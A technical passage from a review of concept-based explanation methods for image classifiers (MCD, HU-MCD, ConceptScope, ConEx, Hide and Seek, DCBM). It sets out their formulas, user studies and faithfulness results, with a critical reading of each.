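MCD's scores depend on a simple property of many image classifiers. After the last hidden layer, only linear operations remain. If $\phi$ is the vector of features in that layer, averaged over the image, the score of a class is $\phi\cdot w+b$, where $w$ contains the class's weights and $b$ is a constant. MCD splits the feature vector into a part $\phi^l$ for each of the $n$ concepts and a part for the residual, which takes number $n+1$. The class score then splits in the same way:

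$$\phi\cdot w=\sum_{l=1}^{n+1}\phi^l\cdot w$$

Vielhaben and colleagues call this the completeness relation. Each term is the relevance of one concept, which is the amount that concept adds to or subtracts from the score.

For example, take the features $\phi=(3,2)$, the weights $w=(2,1)$ and two concepts with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The feature vector splits into

$$(3,2)=1\cdot(1,0)+2\cdot(1,1)=(1,0)+(2,2)$$

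The first concept contributes $(1,0)\cdot(2,1)=2$ and the second contributes $(2,2)\cdot(2,1)=6$. Their sum is 8, the same as $(3,2)\cdot(2,1)$. This sum is exact and, unlike EAC's, needs no surrogate. It applies to the class score before the classifier converts scores into probabilities.

The contributions would add up just as exactly if the concepts were meaningless. If the second direction were $(0,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$, the contributions would be 6 and 2, which again make 8. The concept $(1,0)$ would contribute 6 instead of 2, although neither the image nor that concept has changed. A concept's relevance therefore depends on which other concepts are in the set, unless they are all at right angles to each other. Vielhaben and colleagues tried forcing right angles and found that one broad concept then received nearly all the relevance. In a photograph of a golden retriever, the versions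 with this restriction did not separate the head from the fur.

The split also has to be unique. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that no two subspaces overlap, but this is not quite enough to guarantee uniqueness. For example, no two of the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ overlap, yet $(3,2)$ can be written as a sum of multiples of them in infinitely many ways. This kind of redundancy is unlikely to occur by accident in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, but the risk grows with the number and size of the concepts.

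Since the total is always right, a user learns more from the size of the residual. Suppose $(1,1)$ is the only concept. The residual is then the direction at right angles to it, $(1,-1)$, and the two contribute 7.5 and 0.5. For a whole class, Vielhaben and colleagues calculate how much of the weight vector the concepts cover:

$$\eta=1-\frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

Here $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ that lies in the residual. In the example it is $(0.5,-0.5)$, so the completeness score $\eta$ is $1-0.5/5=0.9$.

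Grobrügge and colleagues report completeness scores between 0.65 for "airliner" and 0.79 for "police van". These scores are hard to judge because they list the number of clusters for each class but not the dimensions of the subspaces. A random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions covers a tenth of $|w|^2$ on average, and a larger one covers more. In MCD's experiments, about five 44-dimensional concepts together reached 0.5, where chance would give about 0.1, so those concepts clearly captured something the classifier uses. If HU-MCD's concepts are equally large, its 11 concepts for "airliner" would cover about 0.24 by chance and its 20 for "police van" about 0.43.

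The number of dimensions also matters when comparing methods. Vielhaben and colleagues report that plain PCA, which gives each concept a single direction, needed about 147 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, 30 times as many as MCD. But those 147 directions are fewer than the roughly 210 dimensions in MCD's five concepts. MCD needs fewer concepts because each one spans more dimensions, and a user has to grasp 44 dimensions from a handful of example images.

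Completeness also varies between classifiers. For the class "beach wagon", five MCD concepts reached a completeness of 0.89 in one ResNet50 and 0.49 in another trained with a newer procedure. A low score may therefore mean that the classifier uses many different features, rather than that the method failed to find them.

HU-MCD also loses some of MCD's exactness. MCD runs the classifier once on the whole image, so the concepts' contributions add up to the image's score. HU-MCD runs it separately on each segment, so the contributions add up to that segment's score alone. Because the earlier layers are not linear, the segment scores need not add up to the score of the whole image. In return, HU-MCD's regions have clean borders, whereas MCD's follow the coarse grid of the last layer and look like blocks.

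### Whether people can tell the concepts apart

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in an online study with 41 participants. Each task showed an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example images. Participants had to pick the concept that the highlighted region belonged to. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The images came from ten ImageNet classes. Each participant did one task per method for five of these classes, so the matching scores are based on 205 answers per method.

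| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

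HU-MCD has the best result on every measure, though its lead over ACE in the last row is very small. MCD's concepts were recognisable half the time, but people matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute the poor matching to how similar MCD's concepts looked within a class. Their own settings may have added to this similarity by splitting broad concepts into near-copies, since they made MCD produce at least five concepts for every class to have enough to choose from.

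The study excluded participants who failed attention checks or matched less than 20% of the regions correctly. That is the rate expected from picking one of five concepts at random, but it is only a rough estimate of chance because participants could choose up to three concepts or none. The paper does not report how many people the 20% rule removed. Someone with fewer than three correct answers out of 15 may have been careless or may have found the concepts baffling, and excluding people who were baffled makes all the methods look more intelligible than they are. The rule cannot easily explain the 27-point gap between HU-MCD and ACE, because every participant judged all three methods.

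This is a more demanding test than EAC's and DSEG-LIME's studies, in which people only said which explanation they preferred. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the concept that the method itself had assigned to the region. The study therefore shows that people can see what HU-MCD's segments have in common. It did not test whether they could use the concepts to predict the classifier's behavior.

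### Whether the scores match the classifier

To test faithfulness, Grobrügge and colleagues hid or revealed whole concepts in order of importance in 500 validation images, 50 from each class. Like Vielhaben and colleagues, they plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, which removes much of the advantage that large segments had in ACE's original test. When concepts were hidden, accuracy fell faster for HU-MCD than for ACE or MCD. When concepts were revealed, HU-MCD did about as well as MCD or better, and ACE stayed close to chance.

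ACE was at a disadvantage here because it ranks concepts once for the whole class, while the other two methods rank them separately for each image. Vielhaben and colleagues also note that a method can get the steepest deletion curve simply by assigning the whole object to one concept, which gives the user no more information than a saliency map. This is unlikely to be the main reason for HU-MCD's lead, because users in the matching study could distinguish most of its concepts.

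Grobrügge and colleagues also replaced layer masking with a grey fill, once with the segment at its original size and once with it cropped and enlarged as in ACE. Both versions performed about equally, and worse than layer masking, on deletion and insertion. This comparison tests the change in masking separately from the change in segments. There is no similar test of HU-MCD with superpixels, so it remains unclear how much SAM contributes to faithfulness.

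HU-MCD also lacks independent results. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) reports scores for MCD but leaves the row for HU-MCD empty. It describes MCD as computationally demanding and limits it to 10,000 activation vectors per class. HU-MCD uses fewer because it clusters segments instead of grid cells, but it must run the classifier once for every segment.

In the published examples, the fourth concept for "tailed frog" consists of human hands. People often hold these frogs when they photograph them, so the classifier may have learned to treat a hand as a sign of the frog. Grobrügge and colleagues present this as a possible spurious correlation but give no figure for its effect. The cluster shows only that hands recur in the photographs and produce similar activations. A user could test whether the classifier relies on them by checking that their relevance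 is positive and that hiding them lowers the frog's score.

### Attributes without an outline

Many properties that a classifier could use do not have a border of their own, so they are hard to capture with segments. Choi and Lim (2025) raise this objection in *ConceptScope*. For aircraft, they say, HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane tail" or "sky", while their own method distinguishes "military aircraft" from "commercial airplanes" and "landing" from "flying". They also say that HU-MCD has trouble with textures and colours. They illustrate the difference with examples and do not measure it, but it is plausible because HU-MCD assigns each segment to only one concept, even if the segment shows a military aircraft that is landing. They also claim that HU-MCD has no formal way to relate concepts to a class, which seems too strong, because MCD's relevance scores do this for the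 classifier's weights.

ConceptScope finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector of activations as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list. Choi and Lim apply it to CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and represents each patch by a vector $z$ of 1,024 numbers. The encoder converts $z$ into 32,768 numbers, called latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild $z$ from them:

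$$f(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}z),\qquad \hat z=W_{\text{dec}}^{T}f(z)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error of the copy plus a penalty on active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f(z)\rVert_1$$

Choi and Lim print $z$ instead of $f(z)$ in the penalty. This must be a typo, because training cannot change the input. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each patch with only a few latents, so each latent tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Several latents can be active at once, so the same patch can count as both "military aircraft" and "landing".

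There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders produce better concepts than simple clustering. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared them with k-means and PCA on ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled regions. All three methods compressed the activations about equally well, but the autoencoders' latents matched the labelled categories more closely. HU-MCD uses subspace clustering, which differs from k-means, so these results do not show how well HU-MCD would have performed.

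Many latents are useless, however, so Choi and Lim kept only 3,103 of the 32,768. They discarded those that never responded strongly and those that responded to too many images. A language model then named each remaining latent from the five images that it responded to most strongly, at a total cost of about $7. Such names can be imprecise. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), the latent named "tower" also responded to an ostrich's head and to an aeroplane seen from the front.

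Sparse autoencoders also locate concepts less precisely. With a grid of 16 by 16 patches, each patch covers 14 by 14 pixels, and Choi and Lim concede that their masks are coarse and less accurate for small objects. Some newer versions try to improve both location and level of detail. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) first smooth CLIP's patch vectors so that similar regions get similar values. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a short list of latents as well as from longer ones, which pushes general concepts to the front of the list and finer ones to the back. They treat one concept as the parent of another if it is almost always active wherever the other is, as "turtle" is for "turtle shell".

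ConceptScope's more serious drawback for explaining a particular classifier is that its concepts come from CLIP. Choi and Lim built it to describe data sets, and it does that well. For example, it shows that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback sea turtles were taken on beaches. Choi and Lim also used it to sort test images by whether the images contained a class's usual features and usual background, and 34 classifiers all did worst on the images that lacked both. This shows that the classifiers share a weakness, but not which features any one of them relied on. HU-MCD uses the activations and weights of the classifier itself. A sparse autoencoder could do so too, but a new one would have to be trained for every classifier, and Choi and Lim trained theirs on about 1.28 million images.

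Choi and Lim suggest combining their concepts with a separate segmentation model. This could give "military aircraft" a clean outline. It would help less with "landing", because the mask would be the same whether the aircraft was landing or taking off.

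## ConEx: concepts named by a language model and located by segmentation

HU-MCD's clusters, like ACE's, have no names, and two users may describe the same cluster differently. A name such as "yellow beak" makes a finding easier to share and check, because anyone can look for yellow beaks in new photographs. But a reader who sees only the name may not notice that it describes the segments badly.

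*ConEx*, presented by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from concept names. It uses a language model to list the features of a class. It then finds those features with Grounded SAM, the segmenter that accepts text, and measures how much the classifier relies on each. A concept in ConEx is a short phrase attached to a class, such as "yellow beak" for "hornbill", with a set of segments that show it.

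### From a class name to segments

The first list of phrases follows a method from *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), in which Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues built concept bottleneck models without concept labels. For each class, they asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each request twice and combined the answers. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases too similar to a class name, and phrases that matched nothing in the training images.

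Elisha and colleagues used the newer GPT-4o. Its list for "golden retriever" included "floppy ears", "wavy fur" and "black nose", but also "friendly expression". Grounded SAM then looks for each phrase in the images of its class, and ConEx applies two tests:

- occurrence: Grounded SAM must find the concept in at least 15% of the class's images;
- coverage: the concept masks must have an average IoU of at least 20% with the mask of the whole object.

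This left 348 concepts for CUB (a collection of bird photographs), 189 for Stanford Dogs and 3,602 for ImageNet. The appendix gives 4,602 for ImageNet under the same settings, so one figure is probably wrong.

The coverage test needs a mask of the object in every image, which would normally require human labelling. According to the appendix, ConEx gets these masks by prompting Grounded SAM with the class name. This avoids new labels, but the test then compares one set of Grounded SAM outputs with another. If the segmenter regularly outlines a branch together with the bird, the test is unlikely to reveal the error.

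It is also unclear whether the coverage test applies to all of a class's concepts together or to each one separately. The formula joins the masks of all the concepts before comparing them with the object, which gives one value for the class, but the text describes discarding individual concepts. If ConEx tested each concept separately, it would discard most small parts. A husky's blue eyes cover far less than 20% of the dog, yet Elisha and colleagues use "blue eyes" as an example of a concept that ConEx could identify as important.

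On either reading, the test favours concepts that lie on the object. Grass and water lie outside the object's mask, so they reduce the overlap. The human hands that HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" would probably have counted against the set or failed the test. Elisha and colleagues regard favouring the object as an advantage, because it may keep accidental background features out of the explanation. But if the classifier relies on the background, leaving it out makes the explanation less faithful.

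### From segments to a map

ConEx builds a CAV for each concept $k$ from 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts. It runs them through the classifier with a form of layer masking, so that the surroundings have little effect, and subtracts the mean activation of the second group from that of the first. The result is the CAV, $v_k$. ConEx doesn't need Grounded SAM after this point. To explain a new image $x$, it locates the concept from the classifier's own activations, much as Grad-CAM locates a class. It averages the CAV over its positions, which gives one weight $v_{k,h}$ for each feature map $A_h$, and adds up the weighted maps:

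$$M'_k(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h v_{k,h}\,A_h(x)\Big)$$

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1 for "yellow beak". A cell with activations 3 and 1 gets a value of 5, while a cell with activations 1 and 4 gets −2, which ReLU sets to zero. ConEx then scales the values to between 0 and 1 to get the location map $M_k$.

The map therefore doesn't have SAM's clean outlines. For an image of the usual size, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50 is a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, and the user sees that grid enlarged. ConEx uses SAM's precise segments to build the CAV instead. To test whether this helps, Elisha and colleagues built CAVs from whole images that contained the concept. The average cosine similarity between a CAV and new segments of its concept fell from 0.68 to 0.59.

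The location map shows where a concept is, but not whether it matters for the class. For that, ConEx uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an established method that starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it. If $R_h^c$ is the resulting relevance of feature map $h$ for class $c$, the fused map is

$$F_k^c(x)=M_k(x)\cdot\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(v_{k,h})\,R_h^c(x)$$

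A cell scores high only if the concept is present there and the classifier also used the cell for the class. Finally, ConEx blacks out the part of the image where $M_k$ is above its mean and records the relative drop in the probability $p_c$ of the class:

$$w_k^c(x)=1-\frac{p_c(x_{-k})}{p_c(x)}$$

Here $x_{-k}$ is the image with the concept hidden. ConEx adds a tiny number to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The final saliency map is the sum of the fused maps, each multiplied by its weight $w_k^c$. For a whole class, ConEx sums the cells of each fused map and averages these sums over the class's images.

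The weights are easy to read, but they don't divide the credit as Shapley values do. In the earlier example with a dog, some grass and a ball, the full image had a probability of 0.90. Hiding the dog lowered it to 0.16, hiding the grass to 0.66 and hiding the ball to 0.80. The weights would be 0.82, 0.27 and 0.11, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole prediction. The sum can also be too low when two concepts can replace each other. If either the beak or the plumage is enough to recognise a bird, hiding one of them changes little, so both get a low weight.

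The formulas can also give a concept the wrong sign. LRP can give negative relevance, and the weight is negative if hiding the concept raises the probability. If both are negative, their product is positive, and a concept that counts against the class would appear as evidence for it. Elisha and colleagues mention clipping the final map but do not discuss this case.

### Results on insertion and deletion

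Elisha and colleagues compared ConEx with eight saliency methods on three collections of images and three convolutional networks. ConEx had the best score in all 18 comparisons. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, it scored 59.11 on insertion and 8.49 on deletion. The runner-up was IIA, an earlier method from the same group that accumulates gradients along a path, with 58.03 and 9.53. ConEx's leads over IIA were small throughout, between about 0.5 and 1.3 points on insertion and between 0.4 and 1.4 on deletion. Part of the advantage may come from how ConEx measures its weights, because it hides regions and records the drop in probability, as the deletion test does.

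ConEx can use another saliency method in place of LRP. In a separate experiment on ImageNet with a ResNet50, every method did better inside ConEx than alone:

| Relevance map | Insertion alone | Deletion alone | Insertion inside ConEx | Deletion inside ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 12.68 | 58.68 | 8.92 |
| SHAP | 47.54 | 15.49 | 56.99 | 9.84 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 9.48 | 58.96 | 8.65 |
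| LRP | not given | not given | 59.21 | 8.34 |

Inside ConEx, Grad-CAM gained almost 4 points on insertion, enough to overtake IIA used alone. The scores are much closer inside ConEx than outside it, so the choice of relevance map matters less than the rest of the method. Elisha and colleagues say that ConEx also improves on LRP alone, but give no score for it. The figures for Grad-CAM, IIA and ConEx differ slightly from those in the main comparison, perhaps because the two experiments used different samples of images.

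Most of ConEx's improvement over Grad-CAM seems to come from combining concept maps and weighting them by masking, whatever the source of the concepts. Elisha and colleagues kept the rest of ConEx but built the CAVs with the procedures of ACE, ICE, MCD and Visual-TCAV, which needs hand-picked example images. Insertion fell from 59.21 with named segments to between 56.98 and 58.16, still above Grad-CAM's 54.92. They did not test ConEx without the weights, or with random directions in place of the CAVs. Either test would help to separate the effects of the weighting and the concepts.

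The thresholds for occurrence and coverage also affect the result. With both at 40%, only 1,022 ImageNet concepts remained, and ConEx scored 57.41 on insertion and 10.59 on deletion. With looser thresholds of 5% and 10%, the scores were 56.81 and 11.82, and in both cases ConEx did worse than IIA. Elisha and colleagues found that their default thresholds of 15% and 20% gave the best scores, but they checked this on the same network, data set and tests as in the main comparison. ConEx's lead on the bird and dog photographs makes it less likely that the defaults only suit ImageNet, but they may not be right for a new data set.

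ConEx has a clearer lead over other concept methods. When Elisha and colleagues revealed or hid whole concepts on the ResNet50, ConEx scored 51.20 on insertion and 8.74 on deletion, compared with 48.16 and 9.56 for MCD, the next best. However, the comparison included only ACE, ICE and MCD. Neither the paper nor its appendix compares ConEx with EAC, DSEG-LIME or HU-MCD, which also take their segments from SAM. There is therefore no direct evidence that naming the concepts first gives more faithful explanations than scoring or clustering SAM's segments without names.

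### Synthetic birds with known parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided unnatural masked images by generating their own pictures. Their data set contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, with 50,000 images for training and 500 for testing. Each species has a unique combination of designs for its beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To remove a part, they redrew the bird without it, which left no hole in the image. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data, so that such images would not be new to the classifier.

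They compare the importance that an explanation gives to each part with the effect of removing that part. There are three main scores, all between 0 and 1:

- Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough for the classifier to keep its prediction, if removing them changes the prediction, and if the explanation does not mark irrelevant parts.
- Correctness measures whether the explanation ranks the five parts in the same order as the drops in the class score when each is removed.
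- Contrastivity tests explanations for two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird in the picture. The explanation for each species should give more weight to the parts that this species shares.

Elisha and colleagues tested ConEx and the five saliency methods that had done best in their main comparison, all on a ResNet50:

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
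|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Score-CAM | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| IIA | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx is best on all three, but its correctness score of 0.64 is weaker than it looks, because a random ranking would score about 0.5. The score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28, compared with 0.22 for Ablation-CAM. All these methods find important parts more reliably than they rank them. Hesse and colleagues had already found correctness to be a general weakness when they tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method.

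This experiment also did not test how ConEx discovers concepts. Elisha and colleagues gave it the five parts as its concepts, so GPT-4o did not have to propose any. ConEx therefore had a list of the parts being tested, while the saliency methods had to score the image without one. Hesse and colleagues advise caution when comparing different types of explanation. The five methods compared with ConEx also did not include integrated gradients, which did best on average among the general-purpose methods in the original study.

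### The study with 58 participants

In the main user study, 58 people did nearly the same matching task as HU-MCD's participants. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. They recognised 70% of ConEx's concepts, 50% of ACE's and 62% of MCD's. They agreed more closely on how to describe ConEx's concepts than those of the other two methods.

Participants in the HU-MCD study had matched 70% of that method's regions correctly, almost the same as for ConEx. But the two results can't be used to rank the methods. ACE scored 58% in one study and 43% in the other, so the tasks were probably not equally difficult.

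The study also provides little evidence about the value of names. Participants judged the concepts from example images and wrote their own descriptions of them, and the paper does not mention showing them GPT-4o's phrases. Checking how often the descriptions matched those phrases would have been informative. In a separate task, participants rated the concept sets of ten ImageNet classes on a 10-point scale, giving 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. These ratings are good, but there was no other method to compare them with. They also measure whether "floppy ears" is a sensible description of a golden retriever, not whether the classifier uses the ears.

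### Location maps for vision transformers

ConEx can rank concepts for a whole class in a vision transformer, but it produces location maps only for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues explain that a transformer mixes information from all its patches, so an activation at one position may reflect something elsewhere in the image. They consider locating concepts in transformers an open problem.

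An earlier method, *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025), attaches a small network to the classifier's feature maps and trains it to reproduce the image embeddings of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The added network can then score any phrase, and the derivatives of that score show which parts of the feature maps it depends on. For a transformer, the method rearranges the patch activations into a grid and treats them as feature maps.

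A region counted as correct if its overlap with the labelled mask was more than halfway between a random region's overlap and an ideal region's. For a vision transformer, 78% of the regions were correct when the concepts were whole objects from ImageNet. On Broden, which also covers parts, colours and materials, the average was only 19%, although two earlier methods scored less than 2%. So location maps for transformers are possible, but they aren't yet reliable for the finer concepts that ConEx is meant to find.

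Kuroki and Yamasaki also give an example of how a named concept can explain a mistake. A ResNet50 classified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. Their method gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when they masked the yellow regions, the network classified the bird correctly. They acknowledge that such contributions generally have no known true values to be checked against.

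### Concepts chosen before anyone examines the classifier

ConEx needs no human to choose the concepts, but its vocabulary still reflects what a language model associates with the class name. The requests to GPT-4o mention only the class, and Grounded SAM works only from the images. Two classifiers trained on the same classes would therefore start with the same vocabulary, even if one recognised birds by their beaks and the other by a photographer's watermark. The CAVs and weights do depend on the classifier, so ConEx can find that a proposed concept is unimportant, but it will miss any important concept that GPT-4o did not propose.

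This matters less for Oikarinen and colleagues, who were building a concept bottleneck model. The vocabulary in such a model determines what the classifier can use, so a list of sensible features is a reasonable design choice. A post-hoc explanation describes a classifier that has already learned its features, and the list is only a guess at what they are.

Language models also propose concepts that no image could show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples from published vocabularies for bird photographs, including "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice". Both phrases passed the filters that Oikarinen and colleagues applied to their vocabulary. ConEx's search for segments should remove some of these phrases, but Grounded SAM does not reliably reject absent concepts. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, its newer version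 returned a mask for an absent concept more than half the time. Grounded SAM might therefore draw a box around a bird's beak for "loud, rasping voice", and the phrase would then enter the explanation with a plausible-looking region.

Later work adds stricter rules. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) asks GPT-4o mini for exactly 25 visual concepts per class, each two or three words long, and bans words produced in earlier rounds. This makes the lists more varied, but there is no reason to think that every class has 25 relevant features. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) generates five vocabularies for CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. Its filters reduce the average from 26.4 to 17.5 concepts per class, removing about a third of the language model's suggestions as redundant or unsuitable.

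A general list of concepts may work better than one written for each class. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared the two in concept bottleneck models built on four networks, and the general list scored between 2.3 and 2.9 points higher on each. The paper attributes the difference to spurious and invented associations in the language models' lists. These scores measure how well concepts predict classes, so they do not directly show which list would better explain an existing classifier. But a general list would at least include concepts like "hand" and "water" for every class, whether or not a language model associates them with frogs.

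### Hide and Seek: named concepts without access to the network

ConEx needs the classifier's activations. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, published in October 2026, use only its outputs. The user supplies the names of the concepts, and the method measures the effect of each one in four steps:

1. SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, converts the concept's name into a vector and selects the 50 images from a collection that match it best.
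2. SigLIP divides each of these images into square patches and compares each patch with the vector. The method marks the patches whose similarity is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 7% of them.
3. The method hides the marked patches. It tries seven fills, such as black, blur and noise, and keeps the one that SigLIP's image vectors suggest has removed the concept best.
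4. It runs the classifier on the original and the masked image and subtracts the second probability from the first.

The difference is the concept's score for that image. To score the concept across all the images, the method averages the differences and divides by their standard deviation, so a concept with erratic results gets a low score. The method can only hide a concept that has a location in the image, so Tokas and colleagues exclude concepts like lighting and happiness. The patches are also much coarser than SAM's masks. But the same procedure works for other kinds of model. For example, Tokas and colleagues measured how hiding an object changed the balance of male and female words in ten systems that write captions for photographs. Nine of the ten associated a tie with men.

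To check the scores, Tokas and colleagues computed reference values by blacking out concepts in 100 images each and averaging the drop in probability. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they used existing hand-labelled masks. For COCO-Stuff, which shows everyday scenes, they made the masks with Grounding DINO and SAM. They then calculated the rank correlation between the reference values and the scores from Hide and Seek, TCAV and PCBM, a surrogate concept bottleneck model trained to imitate the classifier:

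| Method | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, transformer | CelebA, ConvNeXt | COCO-Stuff, ResNet18 | COCO-Stuff, transformer | COCO-Stuff, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.615 | 0.507 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.257 |
| TCAV | 0.319 | 0.213 | 0.192 | 0.030 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| PCBM with SigLIP | 0.208 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.163 | 0.211 | 0.214 |

Hide and Seek is clearly ahead on CelebA, but the comparison is partly circular. The reference values come from hiding a concept and measuring the drop in probability, which is how Hide and Seek works, while TCAV and PCBM measure something else. Tokas and colleagues also compared encoders and settings by their correlation with the same reference values. The results depend heavily on the encoder. With CLIP instead of SigLIP and no other change, Hide and Seek's correlation for the ResNet18 on CelebA was 0.237, below TCAV's 0.319.

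Given this similarity, the correlations on COCO-Stuff are surprisingly low. Both sets of scores measure the effect of hiding the same named concept from the same classifier. The differences must come from which images are used, which pixels are hidden, what replaces them and how the results are averaged. Two users could therefore rank the same concepts quite differently if one located them with SAM and the other with SigLIP's patches.

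Tokas and colleagues address the circularity with an experiment that doesn't use the reference values. They added a block, coloured according to class, to a growing share of the training images and trained a new classifier for each share. The more images contained the block, the more the classifier could rely on it and ignore the real concepts, so the concepts' scores should fall. The size of Hide and Seek's scores followed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and none of the three versions of PCBM had a positive correlation on both collections. The paper's text and the table's caption describe the experiment inconsistently. The text mentions accuracy on images without the block at 4 shares, and the caption mentions the gap between two accuracies at 11.

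The experiment shows that Hide and Seek can detect when a classifier stops relying on the listed concepts. But the experiment averages the scores of all the concepts, so it doesn't test whether the method ranks them correctly. Because the coloured block was not on the list, a user would have seen every score fall without learning what the classifier was relying on instead.

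## Classifiers that predict from segment concepts: DCBM and SEG-MIL-CBM

A concept bottleneck model does not need a post-hoc explanation to show which concepts it uses, because it predicts the class from the concept scores alone. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such a model as two functions in sequence:

$$f(x)=q(h(x))$$

Here $h$ gives the image $x$ a score for each concept, and $q$ turns the scores into a prediction. If $q$ is a weighted sum, each concept contributes its score times its weight, which can be computed without a surrogate model or masking. The class score is exactly the sum of these contributions plus a constant.

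Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the idea to bird photographs and to grading osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, where the concepts include findings such as bone spurs. Sinha and Zhang give the training objective, which combines two errors:

$$\min_{h,q}\ \mathcal{L}_Y\big(q(h(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_C\big(h(x),c\big)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the class $y$, the second is the error in predicting the concept labels $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The second term trains each score to predict the concept it is named after, which requires the correct value of every concept for every training image. The bird dataset CUB has 312 attributes and 11,788 photographs, so labelling it completely takes about 3.7 million judgments.

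In return, users can correct the model. If it wrongly finds a bone spur, a doctor can change that score and run $q$ again. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the usual way is to set the score to the 5th percentile of its observed values to mark the concept as absent, or to the 95th to mark it as present.

### DCBM: image crops as concepts

Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025), in *DCBM*, replaced the concept labels with image regions. DCBM, a "data-efficient" concept bottleneck model, builds a classifier on top of CLIP:

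1. Choose 50 training images per class at random.
2. Find regions in them with a segmentation or detection model, and cut out a rectangle around each region.
3. Convert each crop into a vector with CLIP's image encoder, which stays unchanged throughout.
4. Group the vectors with k-means, usually into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
5. Score every training image on every concept, and fit a linear layer that predicts the class from the scores. A penalty on large weights keeps the number of important concepts down.
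6. If the user wants names, give each concept the common English word whose CLIP vector is closest.

If $e(x)$ is CLIP's vector for an image and $c_j$ the centre of cluster $j$, the concept's score is

$$a_j(x)=\frac{\langle e(x),c_j\rangle}{\lVert c_j\rVert^2}$$

For $e(x)=(3,1)$ and $c_j=(1,1)$, it is $4/2=2$.

DCBM uses segmentation only to build its concepts. It describes a new photograph with a vector for the whole picture, so a concept's score does not show where the concept is, and a concept can score highly without being in the picture. For one correctly classified photograph of an ambulance, the second most important concept was a stethoscope, although the picture contained no stethoscope. This can happen because DCBM uses CLIP, which gives related things similar vectors. The concepts' names can also be odd. One of the main concepts for a hockey photograph was "thirds", which Prasse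 and colleagues connect with the game's three periods. They advise users to trust the example crops more than the names.

For ImageNet, step 1 selects 50,000 images, 96% fewer than are used by methods that search the whole training set for concepts. A second random selection gave almost the same accuracy, 77.5% instead of 77.4%. This reduction applies only to finding the concepts, because the linear layer still learns from all the labelled images. When Prasse and colleagues also trained the linear layer on only 50 images per class, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on ImageNet and 6 on Places365, a collection of scenes.

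### DCBM's accuracy

The natural yardstick is a linear probe, a linear layer that predicts the class directly from CLIP's vectors, without concepts. With the largest CLIP network, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83.9 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 83.6 | 55.6 | not given | 86.0 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues' model | not given | 49.4 | 80.1 | 83.9 |
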